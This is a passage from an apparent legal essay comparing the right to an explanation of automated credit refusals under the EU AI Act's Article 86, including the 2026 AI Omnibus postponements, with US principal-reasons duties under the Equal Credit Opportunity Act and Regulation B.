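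Framing explanation as a right or a duty seems to affect the penalties, but only because of which articles the Act lists as subject to fines. It sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the deployers' duties in Article 26, but the list omits the right to an explanation in Article 86. Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that each member state must provide its own effective penalties for refusing an explanation. When the EU amended the list in July 2026, it added some duties to share information between suppliers and developers and again left out Article 86. The EU's AI Office can fine the firms it supervises directly for breaching any provision, but an ordinary bank's credit model would rarely come under it. The legislators could have added Article 86 to the list without changing the article's wording.

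A person can enforce Article 86 in court, but compensation is hard to get. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, a rejected loan applicant who wants damages must show that the bank failed to explain its decision properly, that this kept her from challenging the decision in time, and that the challenge would have succeeded. She may need the missing explanation to prove the last point. She generally cannot use Austria's free or inexpensive consumer conciliation service either, because it handles disputes arising from contracts and the bank refused to make one with her.

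### What applies in December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed much of this scheme shortly before it was due to take effect. Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and that appears to include Article 86, because the Omnibus does not postpone the chapter that contains it. But the Omnibus delayed the main rules on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. These include developers' duty to inform deployers and deployers' duty to tell people that they use such a system.

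The right therefore applies for now without the duties meant to support it. An applicant may ask the bank to explain its decision, but the AI Act does not yet oblige the bank to tell her that it used an AI system, or the developer to give the bank what it needs to answer her. Wendehorst and Dorffner suggest a partial remedy for people who only suspect that a firm used such a system. They think the firm should have to give some account of how it reached its decision if there is objective evidence for the suspicion, such as frequent use of these systems in that industry.

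Lenders also have two arguments that Article 86 doesn't apply to them yet. The European Union postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender can argue that no credit model is legally high-risk before December 2027. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use by that date unless their design later changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. As worded, this exemption covers the whole Act except the banned practices. A court might read it more narrowly, because the preamble to the amendment is mostly about the requirements for selling such systems. Until a court does, a private bank that keeps its old model has a good argument that it has no duties under Article 86.

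Enforcement is also incomplete. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the amendment's publication in July, reports that several member states had not yet appointed the authorities that will supervise certain AI systems. In practice, the GDPR remains the applicant's better source of an explanation, at least for automated decisions. In November 2025, the Commission also proposed amendments to the GDPR, in a separate measure from the one that changed the AI Act.

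### Principal reasons in American credit law

American law gives lenders the same duty to explain a refusal whether a loan officer or a model made the decision, in line with Jongepier and Keymolen's symmetry thesis. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a creditor normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses her, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

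The explanation needs little detail. In the loan case, the bank could write that the applicant's debts were too high relative to her income and her credit history was too short. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so the bank could leave out the target of 0.36 and any defence of the cut-off. But the Act makes no exception for models that a creditor bought or can't understand, so a bank that can't get the principal reasons out of its vendor's model has to find another way to decide.

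Even a short list of reasons may influence which data lenders use. Pasquale imagines a lender that trains its model on 500 facts about each of 100,000 people, including the websites they visited, the food they bought, the music they heard and whether they voted. If grocery purchases were a main reason for a refusal, the lender would have to say so, and might prefer to stop using grocery data. The applicant could still find it hard to check whether that data was accurate. Pasquale notes that the Fair Credit Reporting Act, another federal law, doesn't require lenders to disclose the data behind many kinds of algorithmic lending, and that guidance on the notices remains underdeveloped.

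The Equal Credit Opportunity Act states both a right and a duty. A refused applicant "shall be entitled to a statement of reasons", and the next sentence describes how the creditor satisfies "this obligation". Applicants can sue for damages, and federal agencies can also enforce the rule. Nothing would change for applicants or agencies if Congress had mentioned only the obligation and kept the same remedies. The wording also doesn't show whether the right or the duty is morally basic, since a legislature can create a legal right to enforce a moral duty, or a legal duty to protect a moral right.

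Whether the creditor states its reasons at once or waits for a request makes a larger difference. Suppose two banks each refuse 1,000 people. One sends all of them its reasons, while the other tells them they have 60 days to ask, and 80 do. Both banks have obeyed the law, but 920 of the second bank's applicants never learn why it turned them down.
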